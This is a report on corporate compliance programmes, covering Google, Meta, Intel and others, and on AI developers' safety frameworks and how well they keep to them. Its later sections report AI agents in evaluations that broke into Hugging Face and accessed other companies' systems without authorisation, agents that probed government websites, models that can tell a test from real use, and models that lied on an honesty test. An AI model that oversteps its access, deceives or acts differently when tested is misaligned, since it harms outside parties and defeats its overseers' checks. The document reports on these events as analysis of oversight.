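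The Swiss engineering company ABB settled a third foreign bribery case in 2022, after settlements in 2004 and 2010, and received another deferred prosecution agreement. In 2019, the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson agreed to pay more than $1 billion over bribery, then broke its agreement by withholding information from prosecutors. It pleaded guilty in 2023 and paid a further $206 million.

Boeing's case shows how hard it is for prosecutors to punish a failed programme. The company settled in January 2021 over its deception of the regulator about the 737 MAX, and promised to strengthen its compliance programme. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. In 2025 prosecutors instead agreed to drop the charge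 in return for promises that included spending $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

Settlements may still do some good despite these cases, because a very large company has so many employees that it may offend again even after real improvement. If its chance of a detected crime were 5 per cent a year, it would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one more within ten years. Halving the yearly risk would still leave a 22 per cent chance. Monaco's figure is also the share of settlements that went to repeat offenders, not the share of settling companies that offended again. But when a company breaks its promise to reform and receives another settlement, other companies have less reason to take such promises seriously.

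The Justice Department has since moved towards rewarding companies for reporting offences. Under a policy its Criminal Division revised in May 2025, prosecutors will not charge a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the offence. Fixing the problem includes having an effective programme, but a programme alone is not enough. A company that cooperates and reforms but did not report its misconduct will normally get at most half off its fine, even if its programme had prevented many other offences.

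## Internal compliance at large technology firms

When American prosecutors assess an antitrust programme, they now ask how the company preserves its employees' messages. For years Google's staff discussed business in a chat system that deleted many messages after a day, even while the company faced lawsuits in which those messages might have been evidence. Google also trained its employees to write carefully about legally sensitive subjects. Many antitrust programmes include such training, but three federal judges have criticised how Google used it.

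### Google's deleted chats

Google began limiting its written internal records in 2008, while regulators were examining its planned advertising deal with Yahoo, the *New York Times* reported in 2024. Managers sent staff a memo asking them to think twice before writing about "hot topics", and the company set its chat tool to stop keeping messages by default. For years afterwards, Google deleted chat messages after 24 hours unless an employee clicked a "history on" button, according to Deccan Herald's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence*.

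A company can normally delete old messages, but once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must take reasonable steps to keep the relevant ones. If it doesn't, and nobody can recover them, the judge may order a remedy. The judge may let jurors assume that the lost messages were damaging to the company, but only if the company meant to keep them from its opponent.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in 2020 over its Android app store. Google told several hundred employees to preserve evidence, but let each of them decide, chat by chat, whether to save their messages. According to court papers collected by Benjamin Edelman in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, the company argued that it had taken "reasonable steps" and that the plaintiffs could not explain why chats would contain anything missing from its emails and contracts. In March 2023, Judge James Donato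 found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the case. He ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs on the issue. He later told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found for Epic.

Google's deletion of chats also came up in two federal monopoly cases. In a request for sanctions, the Justice Department alleged that Google should have stopped the deletions in mid-2019, when it expected the first case, and that it falsely said it had. Google denied mishandling evidence, and changed its chat policy in 2023.

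In the first case, over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta also criticised Google's "Communicate with Care" training, which told employees to include a lawyer in any written message about certain contracts with phone makers and other partners. For other sensitive emails, it told them they could add a lawyer, mark the email as privileged and ask the lawyer a question. Privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, not every email sent to a lawyer. Google's outside lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of documents that turned out not to be privileged. According to a filing summarised by Edelman in *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has admitted marking emails as privileged when he was not seeking legal advice.

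| Judge and case | View of Google's conduct | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Donato, app store, 2023 | Google meant to keep chats from its opponents | Legal costs, and an instruction that jurors could infer the chats were damaging |
| Mehta, search, 2024 | "Taken aback by the lengths to which Google goes" to avoid a paper trail | None, because it would not have changed the result |
| Leonie Brinkema, advertising technology, 2025 | Disregard for the rules on evidence and misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable" | None, because the surviving evidence already proved the case |

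Judge Mehta did not punish Google for deleting chats, but warned that it might not be so lucky next time. Judge Brinkema did not punish it either. Google lost all three cases despite deleting chats, but a company can lose such cases and still gain from the practice overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that deleting chats cuts the chance of losing a $1 billion case from 50 to 45 per cent. The company would save $50 million on average, far more than it would probably pay in legal costs to argue about the chats. The practice may also discourage some plaintiffs from suing.

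In 2025 Google agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance, to settle a lawsuit in which shareholders blamed its directors for its antitrust troubles. It also agreed to set up a board committee to oversee the work. Google denied wrongdoing.

### Intel's model programme

*Playing by the Rules: How Intel Avoids Antitrust Litigation*, a 2001 *Harvard Business Review* article, praised Intel's surprise searches and staged cross-examinations. David Yoffie, one of its two authors, sat on Intel's board. As the title suggests, the article's measure of success was a lack of lawsuits, which is easier to observe than lawful conduct.

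In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel a record €1.06 billion for two practices meant to exclude its rival AMD. The first was a set of rebates to computer makers, including Dell and HP, on condition that they bought all or nearly all of a certain type of processor from Intel, along with payments to a retailer that sold only computers with Intel chips. The second was a series of payments to HP, Acer and Lenovo to cancel, delay or restrict particular products that used AMD's chips. The courts have since rejected most of the Commission's case:

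| Date | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | The EU's General Court rejects Intel's appeal | €1.06 billion |
| September 2017 | The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, orders the General Court to look again at whether the rebates could exclude an equally efficient rival | €1.06 billion, under review |
| January 2022 | The General Court finds that the Commission did not prove its case on the rebates, but upholds its findings on the payments for restricting AMD products | Cancelled |
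| September 2023 | The Commission imposes a new fine for those payments alone | €376 million |
| October 2024 | The Court of Justice rejects the Commission's appeal on the rebates | €376 million |
| December 2025 | The General Court upholds the new decision but reduces the fine | €237 million |

The remaining fine is less than a quarter of the original €1.06 billion, so the original figure is a poor measure of Intel's compliance failure. The courts took more than a decade to decide how to judge the rebates, and a company lawyer could reasonably have misjudged them in 2002. Paying a customer to delay a competitor's product is a much clearer offence, and Intel's programme did not prevent it. But the conduct that the Commission punished began in late 2002, after the article appeared, and nobody knows how many offences the programme did prevent.

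Intel also had trouble keeping evidence. After AMD sued it in the United States in 2005, Intel admitted losing some employees' emails. Its system deleted emails automatically unless employees saved copies, and some employees had not. Intel blamed human error. It settled with AMD in 2009 for $1.25 billion. Google later relied on its own staff to save evidence in much the same way.

### Privacy programmes under government order

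Intel and Google designed their own antitrust programmes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has ordered technology companies to set up privacy programmes and pay outsiders to assess them.

| Order | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2011 | Poor security had let hackers take over accounts | Run a security programme, with an outside assessment every two years for ten years |
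| Facebook, 2012 | It shared information that it had told users they could keep private | Run a privacy programme, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years |
| Facebook, 2019 | It broke the 2012 order | Pay $5 billion, create a board privacy committee and have Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, certify compliance |
| Twitter, 2022 | It broke the 2011 order by using phone numbers and email addresses given for security to target advertising | Pay $150 million and run a broader privacy and security programme, with new assessments |

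Facebook hired the accountancy firm PwC as its assessor. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray argued that such assessments were much weaker than the word "audit" suggests. Managers described the company's controls and asserted that they worked, and the assessor tested whether that assertion was reasonable. An assessor could therefore confirm that Facebook followed its procedure for approving apps without finding out what the apps' developers did with people's data.

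In the best-known misuse of Facebook data, a third-party personality quiz app collected data from as many as 87 million profiles, and the data ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 but did not tell the public until 2018, according to International Business Times' *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

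PwC had noticed a related weakness earlier. The *New York Times* reported in 2018 that PwC's 2013 assessment had found only "limited evidence" that Facebook checked how two of its partners, Microsoft and the maker of BlackBerry phones, handled users' data. The FTC removed this finding from the version it published. PwC still gave the programme a favourable overall opinion, so anyone who read only the conclusion would have missed the problem.

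The 2019 order tried to fix these faults by requiring the assessor to gather and test evidence itself instead of relying mainly on what managers asserted, and by letting the FTC approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found serious gaps in the programme, and accused Facebook, by then renamed Meta, of breaking the order. Meta called this a political stunt. The new assessor probably looked harder than PwC had, though the programme may instead have become worse since PwC's assessments.

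The Cambridge Analytica scandal has also led to a far larger penalty. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). Jurors had found that Meta wilfully lied 26 times, including about its outside investigation of app developers after the scandal, as Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* reports. They counted nearly 43.9 million violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of $219.5 billion. Meta will appeal. It argues that jurors never found that anyone in the state saw the statements or was harmed by them, according to International Business Times' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Billion Penalty in New Mexico*.

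Twitter's assessments had a different gap. The company used the phone numbers and email addresses for advertising from 2013 to 2019, and more than 140 million people provided one or the other. The 2011 order separately banned Twitter from misleading users about privacy, but the assessor's task was to review its security programme, and a company can keep data secure while using it for a purpose it has not disclosed.

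Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged in 2022 that the company had never complied with the 2011 order. He told a Senate committee that the FTC let companies "grade their own homework". Twitter said that his account was inaccurate and that it had dismissed him for poor performance.

However, the FTC later credited Twitter's staff with preventing a violation of its order. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, he told employees to give outside writers full access to its internal records. According to a 2024 letter from Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, security staff worried that full access would violate the order, so they limited what the writers could see. Without the order, they would have had a weaker reason to resist the new owner.

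### Symbolic privacy compliance

The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman thinks the weakness of these programmes is typical of privacy law. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) applies Lauren Edelman's work on discrimination to privacy and argues that regulators come to accept privacy policies, training records, impact assessments and privacy officers as compliance. Waldman adds that companies buy much of this from vendors, whose software reduces a broad legal duty to a series of forms.

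For an earlier article, *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), he interviewed engineers, lawyers and others who worked on technology products. Many engineers understood privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or keeping data secure, and some rarely dealt with their company's privacy staff. An engineer with that view might see nothing wrong with using a securely stored phone number for advertising.

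His findings differ from those of Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who interviewed leading chief privacy officers for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). The officers described privacy as part of how their companies made decisions, not just a matter of following rules. Both accounts may be accurate, because a privacy officer can take privacy seriously but have little influence on the people who write the code. Neither study used a representative sample of companies or measured how much harm the companies' products caused, so they cannot show how common symbolic compliance is.

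### Research on harm to children at Meta

The assessors had to rely partly on what companies told them. Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, allege that Meta's lawyers limited what the company itself found out about harm to children. Both studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality products, and they told a Senate subcommittee about their work in September 2025.

Sattizahn (2025) says in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* that Meta's researchers on sensitive subjects had to submit their plans, data and reports to an assigned lawyer at every stage. In one survey, he says, 44 per cent of virtual reality users reported some harm within three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. He alleges that Meta then removed questions about emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says it ordered him to erase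 evidence that adults had asked children in Germany for sex acts and nude photos.

Savage (2025) makes similar claims in *Statement of Cayce Savage*. She says that Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children experienced in virtual reality, and rejected research into how many of its users were underage. In her view, acknowledging those children would have forced the company to remove them and report fewer active users. American law gives some support to this account of Meta's motive, because a service for a general audience has special duties under the federal children's privacy law only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13.

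Serino reports in *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* that Meta's spokesperson said the whistleblowers' claims were "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The company also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. These approvals make a general ban on such research implausible, but they do not address the claim that lawyers removed particular questions. The two whistleblowers' accounts support each other, though they come from the same part of the company and the same joint disclosure.

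Courts have not ruled on those allegations, but they have considered similar evidence about teenagers' mental health. In a lawsuit by the District of Columbia, Meta argued that attorney-client privilege protected its lawyers' messages to researchers. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected that argument in October 2025 because privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit a crime or fraud, and she found probable cause to think that this exception applied. She noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "button up" parts of their work to limit the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

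Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at trial, and a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026, holding that the exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). The District's appeals court did not necessarily agree with Williams when it refused that July to overturn her ruling before trial. It refused because any mistake in the ruling was not "clear and indisputable" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *Case Updates*).

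Juries have since found against Meta on related claims. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state consumer protection law, partly on accusations that it hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation and harm to children's mental health, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations and set penalties of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered changes to Meta's platforms. Meta said it would appeal and that it had been open about how hard it is to remove harmful content.

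The combined $942 million is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (Associated Press, 2026) puts at about $60 billion. That month Meta also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states over child safety and addiction, a much stronger deterrent. A settlement does not establish whether the former researchers' allegations are true.

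### Deciding what to find out

A company usually cannot measure bribery by its staff because they hide it, but an online platform can learn about many of its harms by asking its users. Sattizahn says that 9 per cent of people who used Facebook's marketplace reported at least one bad experience in a month. A survey of 10,000 randomly chosen users would normally estimate such a rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. People may misremember or decline to answer, but a company with hundreds of millions of users should be able to afford such a survey.

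A firm could also run blind tests. In 2023 New Mexico's investigators posed as children under 14 on Facebook and Instagram. They received sexually explicit material, and adults looking for such material contacted them, according to TechCentral's *Jury finds Meta enabled child exploitation*. Meta could have run the same test and repeated it after each change to its safety features.

Platforms can test whether their products cause harm. In 2020 Meta worked with the research company Nielsen on a study, known as Project Mercury, that asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. Court papers filed by American school districts allege that those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and that Meta then ended the research. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. That concern is reasonable, since people who know they have given up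 Facebook may expect to feel better, but Meta could have designed a better study.

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit research. Questions about abuse can distress children, and a leaked draft can mislead the public. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave journalists and Congress internal Meta research on teenagers, and the company complained that people had misread it. According to Sattizahn and Savage, Meta tightened its control over researchers soon afterwards.

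The New Mexico verdict punished Meta partly for hiding what it knew, so a company with damaging findings now has more reason to publish them. But, as in Arlen's argument about monitoring, the verdict also gives companies a reason not to do the research, because a company that never did it would have had less to hide.

The law of wilful blindness only partly closes this gap. It applies only where liability depends on knowledge. It may then cover an executive who cancels a study to avoid confirming a harm, but it will seldom cover one whose staff have learned not to propose such studies.

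European law deals with the problem more directly. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks of their services, including risks to children, every year and pay for an independent audit. The company still writes the assessment and chooses the auditor, as Facebook did with PwC. Platforms must also give approved outside researchers access to data, which is a stronger check because outsiders can ask questions that the company's lawyers might have removed. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

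## AI developers' safety frameworks and the record of keeping to them

Like the large platforms, companies that build advanced AI models largely decide for themselves which dangers to look for, but many have published what they will do if they find one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most such measures are still voluntary, although a few governments have begun to write some into law.

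### How a framework works

A safety framework is an internal control, like a bank's rule that a second person must approve large payments. The developer tests its models against a threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which safeguards apply. Someone must then decide whether a model has reached the threshold, someone should check that decision, and someone has the power to change the rules.

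The table compares thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind texts that METR quotes. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

| Developer | A model reaches the threshold if it could | What the developer promises |
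|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls, rewards for finding flaws, and security for the weights |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Give novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Security controls during development and safeguards before release |
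| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm on a severe scale | Security for the weights and safeguards on release |

OpenAI calls this level High. A higher level, Critical, covers models that could, for example, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing such a model. OpenAI also has thresholds for cyberattacks and for AI that improves itself. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, but it has thresholds for automated research and for AI systems that could sabotage the company's work.

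A capability evaluation rarely settles whether a model has reached such a threshold. Testers can count a model's correct answers to biology questions, or compare how far novices get with and without its help, but someone must still judge whether the help is "significant" or "meaningful". The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models can now more often tell a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among its limitations.

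An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that management makes the final decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and whether to proceed. The same two people propose changes to the policy. The board must approve these changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors. The board and the trust must also approve any decision to proceed that rests heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create much of the risk anyway.

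Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and gives at least 200 employees the full version. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a model that crosses Anthropic's automated research threshold and the published version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. They must also review all or part of a report, publicly or privately, if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures kept the risk low.

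### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who report a catastrophic danger, and must give them an anonymous way to report it. A developer can still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

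California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum is also small relative to a large developer's revenue. Anthropic was reportedly nearing $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026 (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*), which amounts to $1 million in less than half an hour. Suppose a safeguard would delay a release by a month and cost a developer $50 million in profit. Even if the developer were certain to receive one maximum fine for skipping the safeguard, it would still come out $49 million ahead.

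Other measures differ in who checks the developer and what a breach costs:

| Measure | Main demand | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | No compulsory audit | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | No compulsory audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
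| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, which developers can show they do by signing a code of practice | Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and a board committee | External auditor | None | Signed on 29 September 2026 |

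Illinois goes further than the other two states in checking compliance, because its SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The EU has by far the strongest penalty, which could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. Signatories of the EU code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the voluntary White House accord. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord supports steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. A company that ignores the accord may be embarrassed but faces no legal penalty.

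Some developers now have two frameworks. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. It defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU in May, and said that its older framework also covers internal practices beyond what the law requires.

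A company has an understandable reason to promise less in a document it could be fined for breaching, but a regulator who enforces only that document cannot hold the company to the more detailed promises in its voluntary one. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, adds that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance with its legal framework because it designed the framework to be easy to meet.

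### Scores for promises and disclosure

Stelling and colleagues, of the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how much the twelve published frameworks commit developers to doing. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

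These scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which SaferAI staff helped to write and which comes from industries with decades of practice. The researchers therefore also calculated what a developer would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
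| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Overall | 18 per cent | 54 per cent |

The gap is widest in governance, where developers can most easily borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer's role in detail. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether they had broken a commitment.

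*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that 16 companies kept the eight commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangers and protecting their weights. The paper divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company scores a point on a question if documents it published by the end of 2024 show that it did what it promised.

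The companies' average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, but Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and several of the 11 companies mostly did not develop their own models. The companies had promised to publish some of this information, but not all of it. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little the public can verify than of how often companies break their promises.

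Neither study shows what a company does when its model approaches a threshold and the safeguards would cost money. The best evidence on that comes from particular cases.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them in 2026. Its note on the October 2024 version described a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment.

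Anthropic gives a collective action problem as its reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For its most capable models, it promises to delay in only two situations:

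- It has clear evidence of a significant lead. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has such a lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protection is as good.

In other cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. The argument against pausing alone has some force, since one company's pause does not stop the others. But every developer can make the same argument, and if each waits for strong evidence that the others are safe, none has to pause first. Stelling and colleagues warned that companies which measure their risks against those of competitors could weaken their standards together.

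Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave as another reason that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The people who judged the tests knew that an unwelcome finding could stop the business, much as a firm in Arlen's model knows that monitoring may expose it to a fine.

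People still dispute how firm Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause was. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the earlier text was clearly unconditional and stated when the company would pause. Anthropic's description from October 2024 supports this. However, the May 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* also allowed temporary measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level when the company couldn't immediately put the required safeguards in place.

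### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. It considers its threshold for this risk met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

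Anthropic explains a doubling in the rate of progress using a hypothetical year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. At double the rate, two such years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The company changed the definition as its models came closer to meeting it:

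| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 has not crossed the earlier version of the threshold, but that ruling this out takes more subjective judgement than it would like |
| 24 February | Version 3.0 replaces the old policy |
| 2 April | Anthropic clarifies that it means double the progress in AI capabilities, not double the productivity of researchers |
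| 8 July | Anthropic excludes the case where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing |
| August | Its risk report puts the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

The August judgement was close. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR read the full report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the acceleration was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

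Anthropic announced in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its news or policy pages. The company concluded that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. This is sensible because measurements of progress lag behind the research that produced it. But the company has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check its reasoning.

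The announcement counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted to avoid triggering its own threshold could have waited for more data. By then, however, meeting the threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to pause unless one of its conditions about competitors applied. It must now carry out its plans for stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

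### Disputed releases

The clearest alleged breach is by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which adopted a rule in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49 per cent of the time.

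An exception for coding models might be reasonable, but xAI could have written it into the framework a week earlier. xAI's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because its limit was a number, which made a breach easier to identify. A developer that promises to act when a model gives "meaningful" help can release a borderline model without an obvious breach.

OpenAI relied on unclear wording in its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. Critics said the classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

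The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler saw no ambiguity in the framework's wording. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the High level in cybersecurity "probably" required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. This suggests that the wording was not entirely clear, but that OpenAI chose the less natural reading.

Google's dispute, also in February, was about when a model counts as new. Google had promised to run new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. An updated version of its Deep Think system scored 84.6 per cent on a test of reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said it had also run further safety tests. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, and Gallagher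 suspects that Deep Think had been running on that model. No independent body ruled on who was right in any of these cases before the release.

### Incidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and accessed real companies' systems without authorisation, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*.

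In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter.

The incidents exposed a gap in the frameworks, which concentrated on what people might do with a model after its release. OpenAI required security controls while it developed a High model, but it did not require its full safeguards to be in place until deployment. A test meant to reveal a danger could therefore cause harm itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, acknowledged the growing risks of developing and testing models internally.

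OpenAI paused some work on models that could run code or use the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

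OpenAI added a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the system's computing overhead at about 20 per cent. The problem continued despite the new measures, and in late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research and internal use as well as for release.

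### Delays and withheld models

Developers have also kept to their frameworks at some cost. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Amodei cites the delay of Anthropic's Mythos model as another example, and Mowshowitz agrees that the delay was costly.

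The best-documented case is OpenAI's Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said the work would stay paused until it met the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

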